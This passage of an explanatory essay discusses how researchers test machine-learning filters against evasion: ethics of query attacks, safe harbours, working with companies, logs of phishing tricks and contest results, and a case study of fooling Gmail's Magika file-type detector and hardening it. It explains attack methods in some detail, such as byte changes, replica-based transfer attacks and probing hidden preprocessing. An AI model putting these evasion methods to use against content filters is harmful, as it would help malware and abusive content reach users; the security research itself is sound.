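The people most likely to suffer from the photo test are the site's moderators, who may have to look at whatever the filter isn't sure about. The planned 2,000 uploads are a modest burden. A query attack is a much bigger one. For 200 pictures, the stealthy attack that Debenedetti and colleagues tried would send roughly 62,000 queries and set off 16,000 flags. If the site passed one flagged picture in ten to a moderator who spent 30 seconds on it, the experiment would take up 13 hours of moderators' time. The original attack would send only 45,000 queries but, with more than twice as many flags, take up nearly 29 hours. (The referral rate and the 30 seconds are invented.)

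Server load is usually a smaller problem. Sending 62,000 queries over two weeks means one every 19 seconds, which would barely affect a large site. It might noticeably slow an office's mail server, especially if the server opened every suspicious link in a sandbox.

Other users shouldn't see the pictures either, because they haven't agreed to. The researcher can set each post so that only her own accounts can view it, but the site may check private posts less strictly than public ones. If it does, her results won't apply to a spammer who posts publicly. She has to accept this limitation and report it.

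A mail filter is more dangerous to test, since malware that gets through still works. Nasr and colleagues sent their malware only to their own accounts. Researchers could remove the harmful part of each file first, but a good detector might then correctly let the file through, and they would miscount that as an evasion. Phishing pages are easier to make safe, because a fake login page can look exactly like a criminal's but discard anything a visitor types.

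With cars, the danger is to anyone on the road, which is partly why Sato and colleagues never tested their whole attack in traffic.

Publishing the results can also do harm. Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner first and publish after an agreed time for repair. This works well for a programming mistake that the owner can fix in a few weeks. A model's weakness may have no good fix, as Sato and colleagues found with OpenPilot, so users may still be exposed when the agreed time runs out. The researcher can then publish a general description of the attack and its success rate but withhold the pictures that worked. Attackers learn less that way, but other researchers can't check the result.

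A researcher may also have to warn more than one company. Sun and colleagues found the same live-person detector in 81 apps, so warning only one app's developer would have left the developers of the other 80 uninformed.

### Safe harbours and the case for restrictions

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action if researchers followed established practice for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect the same researchers' accounts from closure.

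In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic had terms on good-faith research, but each company decided at its "sole discretion" whether a researcher had acted in good faith. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that companies should not have this power. Under such terms, a researcher learns whether she is protected only after the company has seen her results, and she is most likely to need protection when those results embarrass the company.

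The wording of the two promises would cover attacks on classifiers as well as chatbots. But each promise applies only to the company that made it, and the campaign has concentrated on developers of generative AI. The promises don't protect someone who tests a mail filter or photo site run by another company. Bug bounty programmes can have similar gaps, as Tesla's did for flaws involving flashing emergency lights.

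In *Ex Parte Letter Class 4* (2024), the industry group HPC and several academics told the Copyright Office that research on AI trustworthiness lacked the legal protection that security research has, and that this discouraged useful work. As evidence, they cited the many people who had signed an open letter about the problem. The signatures show that many researchers are worried, but not how many studies they have abandoned.

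Companies have their own reasons for restricting tests. To the photo site, five new accounts that use false names and post borderline pictures automatically look exactly like a spammer practising. If the site made an exception for anyone who claimed to be a researcher, spammers would make the same claim. According to The Record, the British government worries that a broad legal defence would similarly protect malicious hackers. A company is also responsible to its users for whatever gets through during a test, and a published evasion method may help attackers before the company has fixed the flaw.

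Kumar and colleagues reply that serious attackers ignore terms of use, so the threat of legal action mainly deters honest researchers. They call expansive terms "security theater". This is a good argument against lawsuits but a weaker one against closing accounts, because the terms let a site close a spammer's account without proving a crime, and the spammer then has to pay for a new one. A company could therefore promise not to sue good-faith researchers and lose very little protection.

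Agreeing not to close researchers' accounts would take a site more work, because it would have to recognise the researchers while they were still testing. It would also make the tests less realistic, because every real attacker risks being banned. To correct for this, researchers would need to know when the site would have banned them, and only the company can tell them that.

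## Getting a company to take part

The photo site's staff could tell the researcher things she can't learn from outside, such as what score the filter gave each altered picture, which stage blocked it, and when they would have banned her accounts. If she asks for this information, her study will depend on people who have other work to do and may look bad if her attack succeeds.

A researcher has to find the right person at the company, show how theolder test would benefit it, agree terms with its lawyers, get access to data and systems, run the test without disturbing customers, wait for repairs, and get approval to publish. Any of these steps can end the project. Projects that end this way usually produce no paper, so we can't tell from published collaborations how often companies refuse. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who reported flaws. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major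 vendors about leaked models, and only five replied. A company has more reason to answer a warning about its own product than a stranger's request for help, so requests for help may be answered even less often.

### Finding someone who can agree

Apruzzese and colleagues call contacting practitioners a significant barrier for researchers. They write on their paper's website that the idea for their own collaboration came shortly after a July 2022 seminar, which most of them had attended, at Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts small meetings of computer scientists. A researcher without an invitation to such meetings may have only a company's general contact address.

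Her email may then reach people who each think the matter belongs to someone else. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies don't defend their models against attack. Many didn't know who was responsible for defending them. One said nobody was, another that it was the security programmer's job, and a third that the security or IT staff dealt with it. A data scientist in banking had never worked on a project with the company's security team. These interviews were about defences, but an outside researcher may meet the same confusion, since she would be asking the same kind of people about the same kind of models.

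The company may not control the model either. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* and found that 10 relied on machine learning that another company provided as a service. One respondent expected the supplier to handle robustness. If the photo site rents its nudity filter, its staff can show the researcher what they do with the scores, but she needs the supplier's consent to inspect the model.

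The term "adversarial attack" can cause confusion in the first conversation with a company. Researchers use it for an attack that exploits a model's weaknesses, but to a security specialist every attack has an adversary. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask practitioners whether they test against adversarial attacks, some ask whether there is any other kind. A researcher would do better to describe a specific attack, such as altering pictures to get them past a nudity filter.

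She might also do better to approach someone with a background in security, although the evidence is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals online. Both of their measures of a security background correlated with concern about attacks on models (p = 0.017 and 0.035). The correlations for their two measures of a machine-learning background missed the usual cut-off of 0.05 (p = 0.101 and 0.056). With only 12 people, a few different answers could have removed this contrast.

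### Why companies give these attacks low priority

A company weighs a researcher's request against the problems it already knows about. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues spoke to a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only six, all of them large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on models. One security analyst named targeted phishing and ordinary malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

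The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the usual tool in research on evasion. (The published answers add up to 29, so the count contains at least one error.) Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models and wanted guidance.

These interviews are about six years old, and all the interviewers worked at Microsoft. Their sample left out start-ups. It also included many organisations in fields where security matters more than usual, which, if anything, should have made the organisations look keener than average.

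Mink and colleagues' findings help explain why a company might not take part. Nearly half of their participants didn't know about attacks on models, only one had tested a model against them before release, and none monitored for them. Those who took the threat seriously still had to find time for it in projects with tight deadlines. A defence contractor thought proper protection would need three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Another participant said a bank wouldn't want to give up accuracy for security, because it would lose money.

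The participants came from a freelancing website and worked on things like sales forecasts, property values and transcription. None of them described building a spam filter or malware detector, so companies that sell security products may be better organised. The survey by Kakkad and colleagues is more recent but too small to settle this. Five of its 12 professionals had come across vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, and about two thirds thought that security practices would mainly affect a model's accuracy. (The rest of that study tried out teaching exercises on 15 students, which has little bearing on companies.)

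All three studies were about companies' own defences, and they could support opposite conclusions about research partnerships. A company that won't assign its own staff to a problem probably won't assign them to help an outsider study it. But a company that lacks tools and wants guidance might welcome a researcher who offers both for free. The shortage of staff is probably the deciding factor more often, because somebody inside the company has to explain the system and answer questions even when the study is free.

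### Showing a benefit

In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why robustness to adversarial examples wasn't his team's first priority. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce the discussion that followed. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, replied that an automated search through combinations of changes to a malware file could still find blind spots in a complex product. Konstantin Berlin, who headed the team, asked why Sophos should put this ahead of the many attacks that were more common and already got through. He also bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. Biggio answered that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and had never thought of getting past a whole antivirus product.

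Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point but were talking about different attackers. Berlin meant criminals who attack on a large scale, while many papers assume a subtle attacker. A researcher who wants help from a company like Sophos should therefore say which attacker she is studying and why the company's customers should worry about him.

A company also has less reason to take part if someone else bears most of the loss from an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of an attacker who evades a commercial malware detector, locks a customer's computers and demands a ransom. If the customer pays, the attacker gains exactly what the customer loses. The detector's maker loses very little, because its contract usually protects it from such claims or an insurer covers them. It may even earn money by helping the customer recover. The maker could open the system to a researcher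 and has a reputation to protect, but the customer has more to gain from her work. The photo site has a stronger interest than the detector's maker, since it runs its own filter and has to deal with the complaints.

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that a defender should first estimate how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and then compare that risk with the cost of a defence. The researcher can present her study in the same terms. Suppose altered pictures already cost the photo site $40,000 a year in complaints and extra moderation, and her study would help the staff halve that. If their time and the repair cost $15,000, the site recovers the money within a year. Now suppose nobody has used her attack yet, and the site puts the chance of it at 5% a year. The expected loss is only $2,000 a year, the study saves $1,000 of it, and the site needs 15 years to recover the same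 $15,000. (All these figures are invented.)

A company can have a sound reason to turn down good research. A researcher with a new attack may have a better chance of getting it to take part if she also offers to measure familiar attacks.

### Agreeing terms and getting access

If the people who run the filter agree, the company's lawyers will want to know who may see users' pictures, who pays if something goes wrong, and who decides what the researcher can publish. A written agreement also gives her the permission that an outside test lacks. But the legal review can outlast a student's funding, and the employee who supported the project may change jobs before it ends. The company also takes a risk, because the study may leave it with a written record of a flaw it then fails to fix.

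Access to data is a separate problem. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the most common reason for withholding real data is users' privacy, and employers may also refuse to release code because it would show attackers how the system works. The photo site can't simply hand over pictures that its users tried to post, but its staff could run the researcher's program on the company's computers and give her only the totals. This protects the users, but she can't tell if the program has counted a harmless beach photo as an evasion.

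A researcher will usually need more than one person to explain the system. Several data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they didn't know how other teams gathered or processed the data they used, and a data engineer didn't know what models his team's data would feed. The person who trained a nudity filter may not know how the upload server shrinks pictures, although Sitawarin and colleagues found that this step can determine whether an attack works.

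The records the researcher wants may not exist. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues found that security analysts had little visibility into machine-learning systems. They recommended that developers run the attacks they most fear and check that each one leaves a trace in the logs. If the photo site stored only its final decisions, its staff can't look up the score a picture received last month.

Few outsiders get as much access as Evtimov and colleagues had at Microsoft. A narrower agreement can still be useful if it covers the stages that matter most for the attack.

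### Testing without disturbing customers

The safest place to run the test is a separate copy of the system, where the researcher can send as many pictures as she likes without any user or moderator seeing them. But a copy has no real users, so its accounts have no history, and any rule that depends on what other people are posting will work differently.

The company's staff can let a researcher's test accounts keep running on the live system after the site would normally have banned them, and record when each ban would have happened. She might learn that her attack works on the 300th attempt, but that a real attacker would have lost the account at the 12th. Without the company's help, she couldn't observe both the ban and the eventual success on the same account.

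The staff also need to keep her pictures out of the filter's training data and away from other users. If they keep the pictures from the moderators too, she can't measure how often a human reviewer would have caught the attack. The company could ask a few moderators to review her pictures as a separate task, but people who know the pictures are a test may be more careful than usual.

The same difficulty applies to the security team. Its members may watch the accounts more closely if they know about the test, but otherwise they may treat it as a real attack and spend a night investigating it. At least one senior person should know the schedule and be able to stop the test. If a wrong setting exposes the pictures to the public, the company's customers will see them, so the company will reasonably want the final say on when to stop.

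### Repair and permission to publish

A software flaw usually gets an identification number in a public database and a score for its severity. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues compared machine learning with ordinary software in 2020 and listed several gaps, including in how flaws are tracked, scored and patched. The photo site may be able to retrain its filter on altered pictures, but if the new filter blocks more holiday photos, its staff may keep the old one. A researcher who has promised to wait for the repair could then wait forever, so she should agree on a date instead.

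The company may also want to approve the paper. It can fairly ask to remove personal data and details that would immediately help an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that a paper can remain useful under such limits if it describes the features and the private data without revealing individual records, repeats the experiment on similar public data where possible, and either releases the attacks or describes them well enough for others to make similar ones. Their own paper shows how hard this is, since it doesn't name the company behind the phishing detector and describes Facebook's defences without giving pass rates.

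Fear of embarrassment is a worse reason to hold something back, but a common one. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only 51% of the 88 papers they surveyed came with code, and they suspect that fear of criticism is part of the reason. They cite DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences. Its evaluation was flawed, and critics could find some of the flaws because the developers had published the code. Apruzzese and colleagues want the field to treat such mistakes as lessons. A company whose competitors will read the paper may find this harder than a university would.

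If companies can veto publication, the published evidence can be misleading even when every paper is accurate. Suppose ten companies each allow the same study, the attack works at five of them, and those five refuse permission to publish. Readers then see only the five papers in which the attack failed. Researchers can prevent this by agreeing with each company at the start that it may delay publication and remove secrets but may not block the main result, though some companies will refuse to take part on those terms.

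### Searching a phishing detector's logs

Outsiders can hardly investigate whether real criminals use adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues answered this question in their phishing study. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to the security company behind the commercial phishing detector and examined its logs.

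They limited the search to the 40 domains that phishers most often imitated in July 2022. They started with the 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain that month. Two of the researchers independently went through the screenshots and judged whether each one could be an adversarial example. They stopped once they had 100 possible cases, after going through 4,600 screenshots, about half of the total. The pages they discarded had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo or the changing backgrounds on Netflix's site.

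They then looked for what had confused the detector in the 100 remaining pages:

| What the phisher had done | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the logo or page | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added duplicate forms or images | 10 |
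| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some phishers combined several tricks. Six of the pages, for example, had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking make it harder for software to read the text in a picture, and phishers have used such methods for decades. None of the tricks requires knowledge of the detector's models.

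Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that phishers rely on low-effort methods that probably don't involve computing gradients, which show what changes to an input would shift a model's output most. They admit they can't be certain, because a page optimised with a computer can look the same as one that resulted from a good guess, and only the attacker would know which it was.

The selection of pages leaves a larger gap. The researchers started with pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently, but it would confidently classify a really successful adversarial example as harmless. Such a page would never reach the analysts, so it couldn't be among the 9,174. Subtle alterations would also be easy to miss in a screenshot. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common among pages the detector has difficulty classifying, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. The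 company could look for sophisticated attacks among pages that its detector allowed but customers later reported as phishing, another search that outsiders couldn't do.

Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of the 100 pages for other researchers to use. Anyone can check how the team sorted the pages, but not how it chose them from the 4,600.

### What the organisers of a contest can see

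In a contest, a company invites attackers instead of researchers and sets the rules in advance. In the phishing contest of 2021, with its ten pages and seven detectors, contestants had to alter the code of each page without changing how it looked in a browser. Each detector returned a probability of phishing between 0 and 1, and a page evaded it if the result was below 0.1. Evading all seven detectors with all ten pages gave the maximum of 70 points, and teams with equal points were ranked by how few queries they had used. Four teams reached the maximum within the 42 days:

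| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages took 70 queries, and the winners needed fewer than 350. Measured by queries, their attack was about 31 times as efficient as the fourth-place team's. But the fourth-place team automated its queries, which probably took little human work. The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages are built.

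The organisers gave Apruzzese and colleagues the record of submissions. A public leaderboard had shown every team the score to beat, which was 608 queries from day 12 and 343 from day 41. The winners wrote that they had first considered copying the detectors' models, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leader had used only 343. According to the record, they had made their first submission ten days before any team reached that score. Seven hours after the second team finished, they submitted nine pages that evaded every detector. Apruzzese and colleagues find it hard to believe that the winners had only just started work, though they can't rule it out.

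The figure of 320 queries partly reflects the scoring rules. Criminals aren't rewarded for using few queries and don't know how many their rivals needed. Without the leaderboard, the winners might have chosen an attack more like the fourth team's. The organisers also logged each submission but not the individual queries that teams could make in between.

An earlier malware contest, in 2020, also tested defenders. They submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware, raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files, and answer within five seconds. Attackers then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector, which included a layer that looked for people who queried it repeatedly, stopped 77% of the malware contestants submitted. Yet the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector, mainly by hiding each one inside another program. The 77% is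 an average over all the attackers, and a company facing a skilled attacker could do much worse.

A contest avoids most of the negotiation, because the organisers give permission to everyone at once and no customers are involved. It also leaves out much of what protects a real product. In the phishing contest, attackers saw a precise score immediately, whereas a phisher testing the commercial detector has to wait to see whether the page appears on a blocklist.

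### What each form of cooperation reveals

Companies can also help researchers without running a joint project. In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules for testing and pays for reports of flaws. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend such programmes, with clear guidelines, to help researchers who have difficulty finding a contact, citing Meta's as an example. They also suggest that companies assign staff to answer researchers' requests, as YouTube does. But bounties pay for flaws, and a company may not count a study of how often an attack works as a report of one. The rules can also exclude the attack being studied, as Tesla's did for flashing lights.

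Coordinated disclosure requires even less of the company, since the researcher has already done the test. The company may confirm the flaw or show that it has fixed it, but it doesn't have to explain why the attack worked.

| Form | What the researcher can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Which tests the company allows, and whether it accepts the flaw | Scores, thresholds and anything outside the rules |
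| Coordinated disclosure | Whether the company confirms and repairs the flaw | Which stage failed, and why |
| Published diagram | The order and purpose of the stages | Thresholds and pass rates |
| Joint authorship | Selected logs, and explanations from staff | Whatever the company chooses not to share |
| Residency with full access | Code, models and the connections between them | Little from her, but possibly a lot from her readers |
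| Contest | How many different attackers behave | The rest of the product |

Sharing a diagram requires the least from a company. The outline of Facebook's four layers needed only one employee willing to write it with academics, and researchers can use it to improve any number of replicas. A residency requires the most, and its results are the hardest for others to check because nobody else has the same access. Joint authorship falls between these two and can be limited to one component, as it was for Gmail's file-type detector.

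One form of cooperation can also lead to another. A researcher who has reported a flaw responsibly has shown the company that it can trust her with such information, and she now has a contact there who reads her emails.

### Inspectors, evaluators and auditors

A company can refuse any of these arrangements, but some have accepted outside inspection as a general policy, usually to win customers' trust. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues describe the "transparency centers" of Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, which are secure buildings where visitors can examine source code with diagnostic tools. They suggest that similar centres could one day be used to check machine-learning platforms, models offered as a service, and models inside phones.

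An inspector who reads the code can learn which stages exist and how they connect, which would fill in much of the missing information that makes replicas unreliable. But to learn how often an attack succeeds, she would still have to attack the running system, which she may not be able to do during a visit to a secure room.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a long time but reports to someone outside it. A law can also require a company to hire an auditor. A researcher in either role would not need to find a willing contact for the questions that the agreement or the law covers, but she might for other questions. For example, an auditor who has to check whether a company follows its own safety procedures may never measure an evasion rate.

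Such arrangements also apply only to the companies and systems they name. An evaluator at a large language model developer can test that company's models, but not a mail provider's spam filter, a bank's fraud detector or a manufacturer's cars. Even if the bank uses one of those language models, the evaluator has no access to the bank's own rules, thresholds and human reviewers, and a researcher who wants to study them has to ask the bank.

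## A worked case: Gmail's attachment scanner

Researchers rarely get both an open component and the owner's cooperation. Nasr and colleagues had both when they attacked Magika, the file-type detector that Google publishes and was also using in Gmail. They fooled the model on their own machines, got a malicious file through Gmail, and then helped Google replace Gmail's copy with a model that is harder to fool.

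### How an attachment reaches a scanner

If a criminal emails someone a PDF that contains malware, a scanner built for PDFs is the most likely to catch it. But Gmail also receives Office documents, programs, archives and scripts, each with its own kind of scanner. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magika* that these scanners use too much computing power to run on every file. Gmail therefore has to identify a file's type before choosing a scanner, and it can't rely on the file's name, because the sender chooses it.

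Older tools identify files with hand-written signatures. A PDF, for example, normally starts with the characters "%PDF". Magika uses a small neural network instead. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file, and assigns a probability to each of 113 file types. If no type is likely enough, it returns only "text" or "unknown". Because it ignores the rest of the file, it takes about six milliseconds regardless of file size. On 1.2 million test files, it had an average F1 score of 99%. (F1 combines the share of a type's files that a tool finds with how often it is right when it names that type.) The best older tool scored 88%, even counting only the types it supported.

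Magika's mistakes matter because they can send malware to the wrong scanner, even though Magika doesn't look for malware itself. According to Google's release announcement, *Magika* (2024), the model let Google's specialised document scanners examine 11% more files. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that it sent several million files a day to Office malware scanners that would otherwise not have checked them. They also warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to a file that would make it misidentify the file's type.

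Gmail also looks for signatures of known malware, and its rules on file extensions (the ".pdf" or ".exe" at the end of a name) can determine how it handles an attachment before Magika classifies it. When Nasr and colleagues tried to attach a file called sample.exe, Gmail refused it immediately. A malicious PDF that kept its ".pdf" ending appeared to go straight to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika would have classified it. Magika therefore controls the route of only some attachments, and fooling it helps an attacker only if the file is one of them.

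### Three tests

The study contains three tests of the undefended system, and they measure different things:

| Test | Files | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magika alone, files allowed to break | 1,130 files of 113 types | Magika names the wrong type | About 90% with 5 changed bytes |
| Magika alone, files kept valid | Seven common formats | Magika names the wrong type | 90% with 13 changed bytes |
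| Gmail itself | A malicious PDF | Gmail delivers it | Delivered |

In the first test, the attacker knew every parameter of the model and could change any byte, even if the file would no longer open. Over half of the files needed fewer than three changes to fool the model. The model reads only 1,536 bytes, even from a file of several megabytes, so changing five bytes alters about 0.3% of its input, which is similar to the proportion in other attacks on neural networks.

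These 1,130 files were probably not malware. They came from Magika's test set, ten of each type. When Fratantonio and colleagues collected that set, they excluded any file from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on submitted files, if even one scanner had flagged it. The set also gives every type equal weight, so a rare image format counts as much as PDF. The 90% therefore measures how easily the model mistakes one file type for another, not how much malware would reach the wrong scanner in Gmail.

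The second test required that the victim's computer still recognise and open the file, which is the constraint that matters most to an attacker. Nasr and colleagues changed only parts of the file that the program opening it ignores, such as comments. They tried PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. With enough changes, the attack succeeded every time in all seven formats, though Office documents needed the most. Keeping the file valid raised the number of changes from five to 13 but didn't stop the attack. The researchers confirmed that malware still did its damage for the files in their Gmail demonstration, but they did not confirm this across all the formats.

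For the third test they needed a PDF that would reach Magika. They chose a malicious one from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners had missed, because a file with a known signature would have been blocked whatever its type. They removed the ".pdf" ending so that Gmail would not send it straight to the PDF scanner, and they altered it to mislead older file-type tools as well as Magika. With the Gmail team's permission, they sent it from one of their own accounts to another, and Gmail delivered it.

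Each of these conditions makes the attack less useful to a criminal. He would need malware that the signatures miss, which he may have to write himself. The victim would also receive a file with no extension. The demonstration file still opened in the PDF viewer of Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but another system might not open it in the right program, and the criminal would then have to persuade the victim to rename it. Some people would find such a file suspicious and delete it.

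The published description of the Gmail test also doesn't include a result for an unaltered copy of the PDF with its extension removed. If Gmail would have delivered that copy too, fooling Magika was unnecessary. The researchers concluded that their changes had sent the file to the wrong scanner. That is the most likely explanation, but they present no internal Gmail record showing which scanner received the file.

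The study's summary conflates the tests, so readers can easily do the same. It states that changing 13 bytes evades Magika in 90% of cases and "thereby" allows the researchers to send malware over Gmail. Lagadec (2025) quoted this sentence on a slide in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, a talk at a security conference. The 90% figure is the rate of evading Magika, but someone who saw only the slide might take it for the share of altered malware that gets through Gmail. The signature checks may stop some of that malware first, and the wrong scanner may still catch some of the rest. The study did not measure how often either happens.

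### Giving Gmail a private model

The attack depended on Gmail's model having the same parameters as the public version. Withdrawing the public version would not have removed the copies already in circulation, so the researchers looked for a private version that would do the same job in Gmail without the public version's weaknesses.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knows how Magika works and how to train it, can collect similar files, and can train as many replicas as his resources allow. He doesn't have the private model's parameters, so he uses his replicas to prepare a transfer attack. To simulate this attacker, the researchers gathered about 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub, the sources of Magika's original training data.

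The defender's easiest change is to train the same model again from a different random starting point. Files prepared on one model then fooled the other only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. But the attacker can retrain the model too. If he trains several replicas and looks for changes that fool all of them, those changes are more likely to exploit something that every such model has in common. Even one extra replica helped him noticeably, and with many his success rate approached that of a direct attack on the private model. Giving the private model a different internal design made files prepared on replicas even less likely to fool it, but the attacker again did better with a larger and more varied collection of replicas.

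### Hiding what the model reads

The researchers next tried hiding the preprocessing. Their private model still read 1,536 bytes in three pieces, but each piece could start up to a few hundred bytes away from its public position and have a different length. Changing a byte near the start of the file doesn't help an attacker if the private model doesn't read that byte.

This defense worked well against an attacker with a single model. But the number of sensible places to read from is limited, and an attacker can train replicas that cover many of them. The researchers trained up to 4,096 replicas with randomly chosen positions, and files that fooled all the replicas also fooled the private model more than 90% of the time.

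An attacker needed fewer replicas if he worked out roughly which positions in a file the private model read. He did this by sending it test files with their contents shifted by various amounts and watching how its answers changed. Like the method Sitawarin and colleagues used on image classifiers, this requires seeing the model's answers. A sender can see only whether a message arrives, not what file type Gmail assigned to the attachment, so finding the positions would probably take longer in Gmail than it did in the experiment.

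Hidden preprocessing therefore makes the attacker's job harder but doesn't stop him. A researcher whose only replica of the scanner read the file from the wrong places would also think Gmail was much safer than it was.

### Two defences that change the training

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against adversarial examples. The defender includes altered files, labelled with their correct types, in the private model's training. This helped until the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, when the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when it covered ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. If Gmail's accuracy fell by two percentage points on 100 billion files a week, it would misidentify two billion more of them.

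The other defence changes the public model and leaves the private one alone. The attack relies on the public model's gradients, so the researchers trained that model to have gradients that point in different directions from the private model's. They did this by minimising

loss = classification error + λ × similarity of the two models' gradients

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The public model remained accurate, and files prepared on it transferred less well. But an attacker who knows about the trick can produce more models in the same way, and with enough of them he recovered most of what he had lost.

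### Scrambling the file with a secret key

All of these defences fail for a similar reason. The attacker can train enough replicas that at least one is close to the private model. Nasr and colleagues wanted there to be too many possible private models for this to work. They took their solution from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method.

AES mixes 16 bytes at a time using a secret key. It repeats the mixing in several rounds, until the result looks random to anyone without the key. Gmail's new model splits its 1,536 bytes of input into 96 blocks, puts each through a single round, and is trained on the result. A replica trained with a different key receives a different scrambled version of the same file. A change to the file that causes the replica to make a mistake will usually reach Gmail's model in a quite different form.

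A neural network can still learn from the scrambled files because the same 16 bytes always turn into the same scrambled block, so a pattern that is common in PDFs remains common, though it looks different. One round of AES also mixes the bytes only partly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used more rounds, and it also fell when they used a mode of AES in which each block depends on the ones before it. The single round takes less than a microsecond per file, so speed was not a problem.

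The researchers tested this defence against an attacker with 512 replicas, each with its own key. The attack succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. Some of those successes may not have been due to transfer, because that many changes can confuse a model even when they are unplanned.

A government or a large criminal group could afford to train 512 replicas, but most senders of malicious attachments would choose a cheaper method. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original model for six days and 21 hours on one powerful consumer graphics card. At that rate, training 512 replicas would take almost ten years on one card, or about a week on 512 rented cards. If a card cost 50 cents an hour to rent (an invented price), the attacker would pay about $42,000. He could probably spend much less, since the original model was already very accurate after the first few of its 30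 passes through the training data.

Google put the defence into Gmail, and the researchers report that none of the attacks in their study still work there. They give no figures from a second attempt to send malware through Gmail, so the 20% result is the main evidence for the improvement.

### Attackers the defence doesn't stop

Nasr and colleagues wanted the defence only to ensure that someone who downloads the public model gains no advantage against the private one, and that Magika is no longer the weakest part of the scanner. They don't claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples.

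An attacker who obtained the private model and its key, perhaps an employee or someone who had broken into Google's systems, could attack it directly, as the researchers attacked the first version. An attacker without the key could still skip the replicas and mount a query attack, testing altered files on Gmail itself. The researchers accept that a large enough search could succeed, but Gmail may notice an account that keeps sending malicious attachments. The researchers don't estimate how many accounts this would use up.

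The attacker can also change more than 50 bytes. The researchers found that most common binary formats have room near the start of the file for over 1,000 bytes that an attacker can freely choose, and that even random changes fool the defended model if there are enough of them. They acknowledge that counting changed bytes doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort, and a criminal has little reason to stop at 50. This is the biggest weakness in the 20% figure, which shows that the defended model is harder to fool than the old one with the same number of changes, but not that changing more bytes would take a criminal much effort.

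Other attackers don't have to fool Magika, the file-type model. If an attacker keeps the ".pdf" extension on a file and gets past the PDF scanner, changes to Magika don't affect the attack.

The method may not suit other products either. The researchers suspect it worked because file types differ so much that the differences remain after the scrambling. A nudity filter relies on subtler differences and might lose too much accuracy.

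### What openness allowed and what permission allowed

Because the model was public, the researchers could try thousands of changes to a file without sending Gmail anything. They still had to check that Gmail used the same version, but this took only a few emails. Anyone else could have done most of this work using only the public model, and at least two outsiders did something similar.

In July 2024, a programmer reported a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with complete confidence (lebr0nli, 2024, *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples*). One of Magika's developers replied that a newer version already identified the file correctly, but that making Magika completely proof against such attacks was "likely an impossible task". Lagadec later made a simple alteration to over 1,000 malicious scripts, and the public model labelled all of them as ordinary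 text. His test used actual malware, so in that respect it was closer to a real attack than the test on 1,130 files.

Neither of them could say whether Gmail would have delivered their files. To find out, they would have had to send malware through someone else's service. Nasr and colleagues had permission, so they could try this last step without the legal risk. They also got their test files directly from Magika's developers and could work on the repair with people who knew how much speed and accuracy Gmail could give up. Sato and colleagues had tested defences too, but they had only OpenPilot's public code, and nobody at the company was working with them to put a defence into the product.

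Even with permission, the researchers published less about the rest of the scanner. The study describes Gmail's other stages in words like "appears" and "likely", as an outsider would, and gives no catch rates for the specialised scanners. Perhaps the researchers chose not to look, or Google didn't want the details published.

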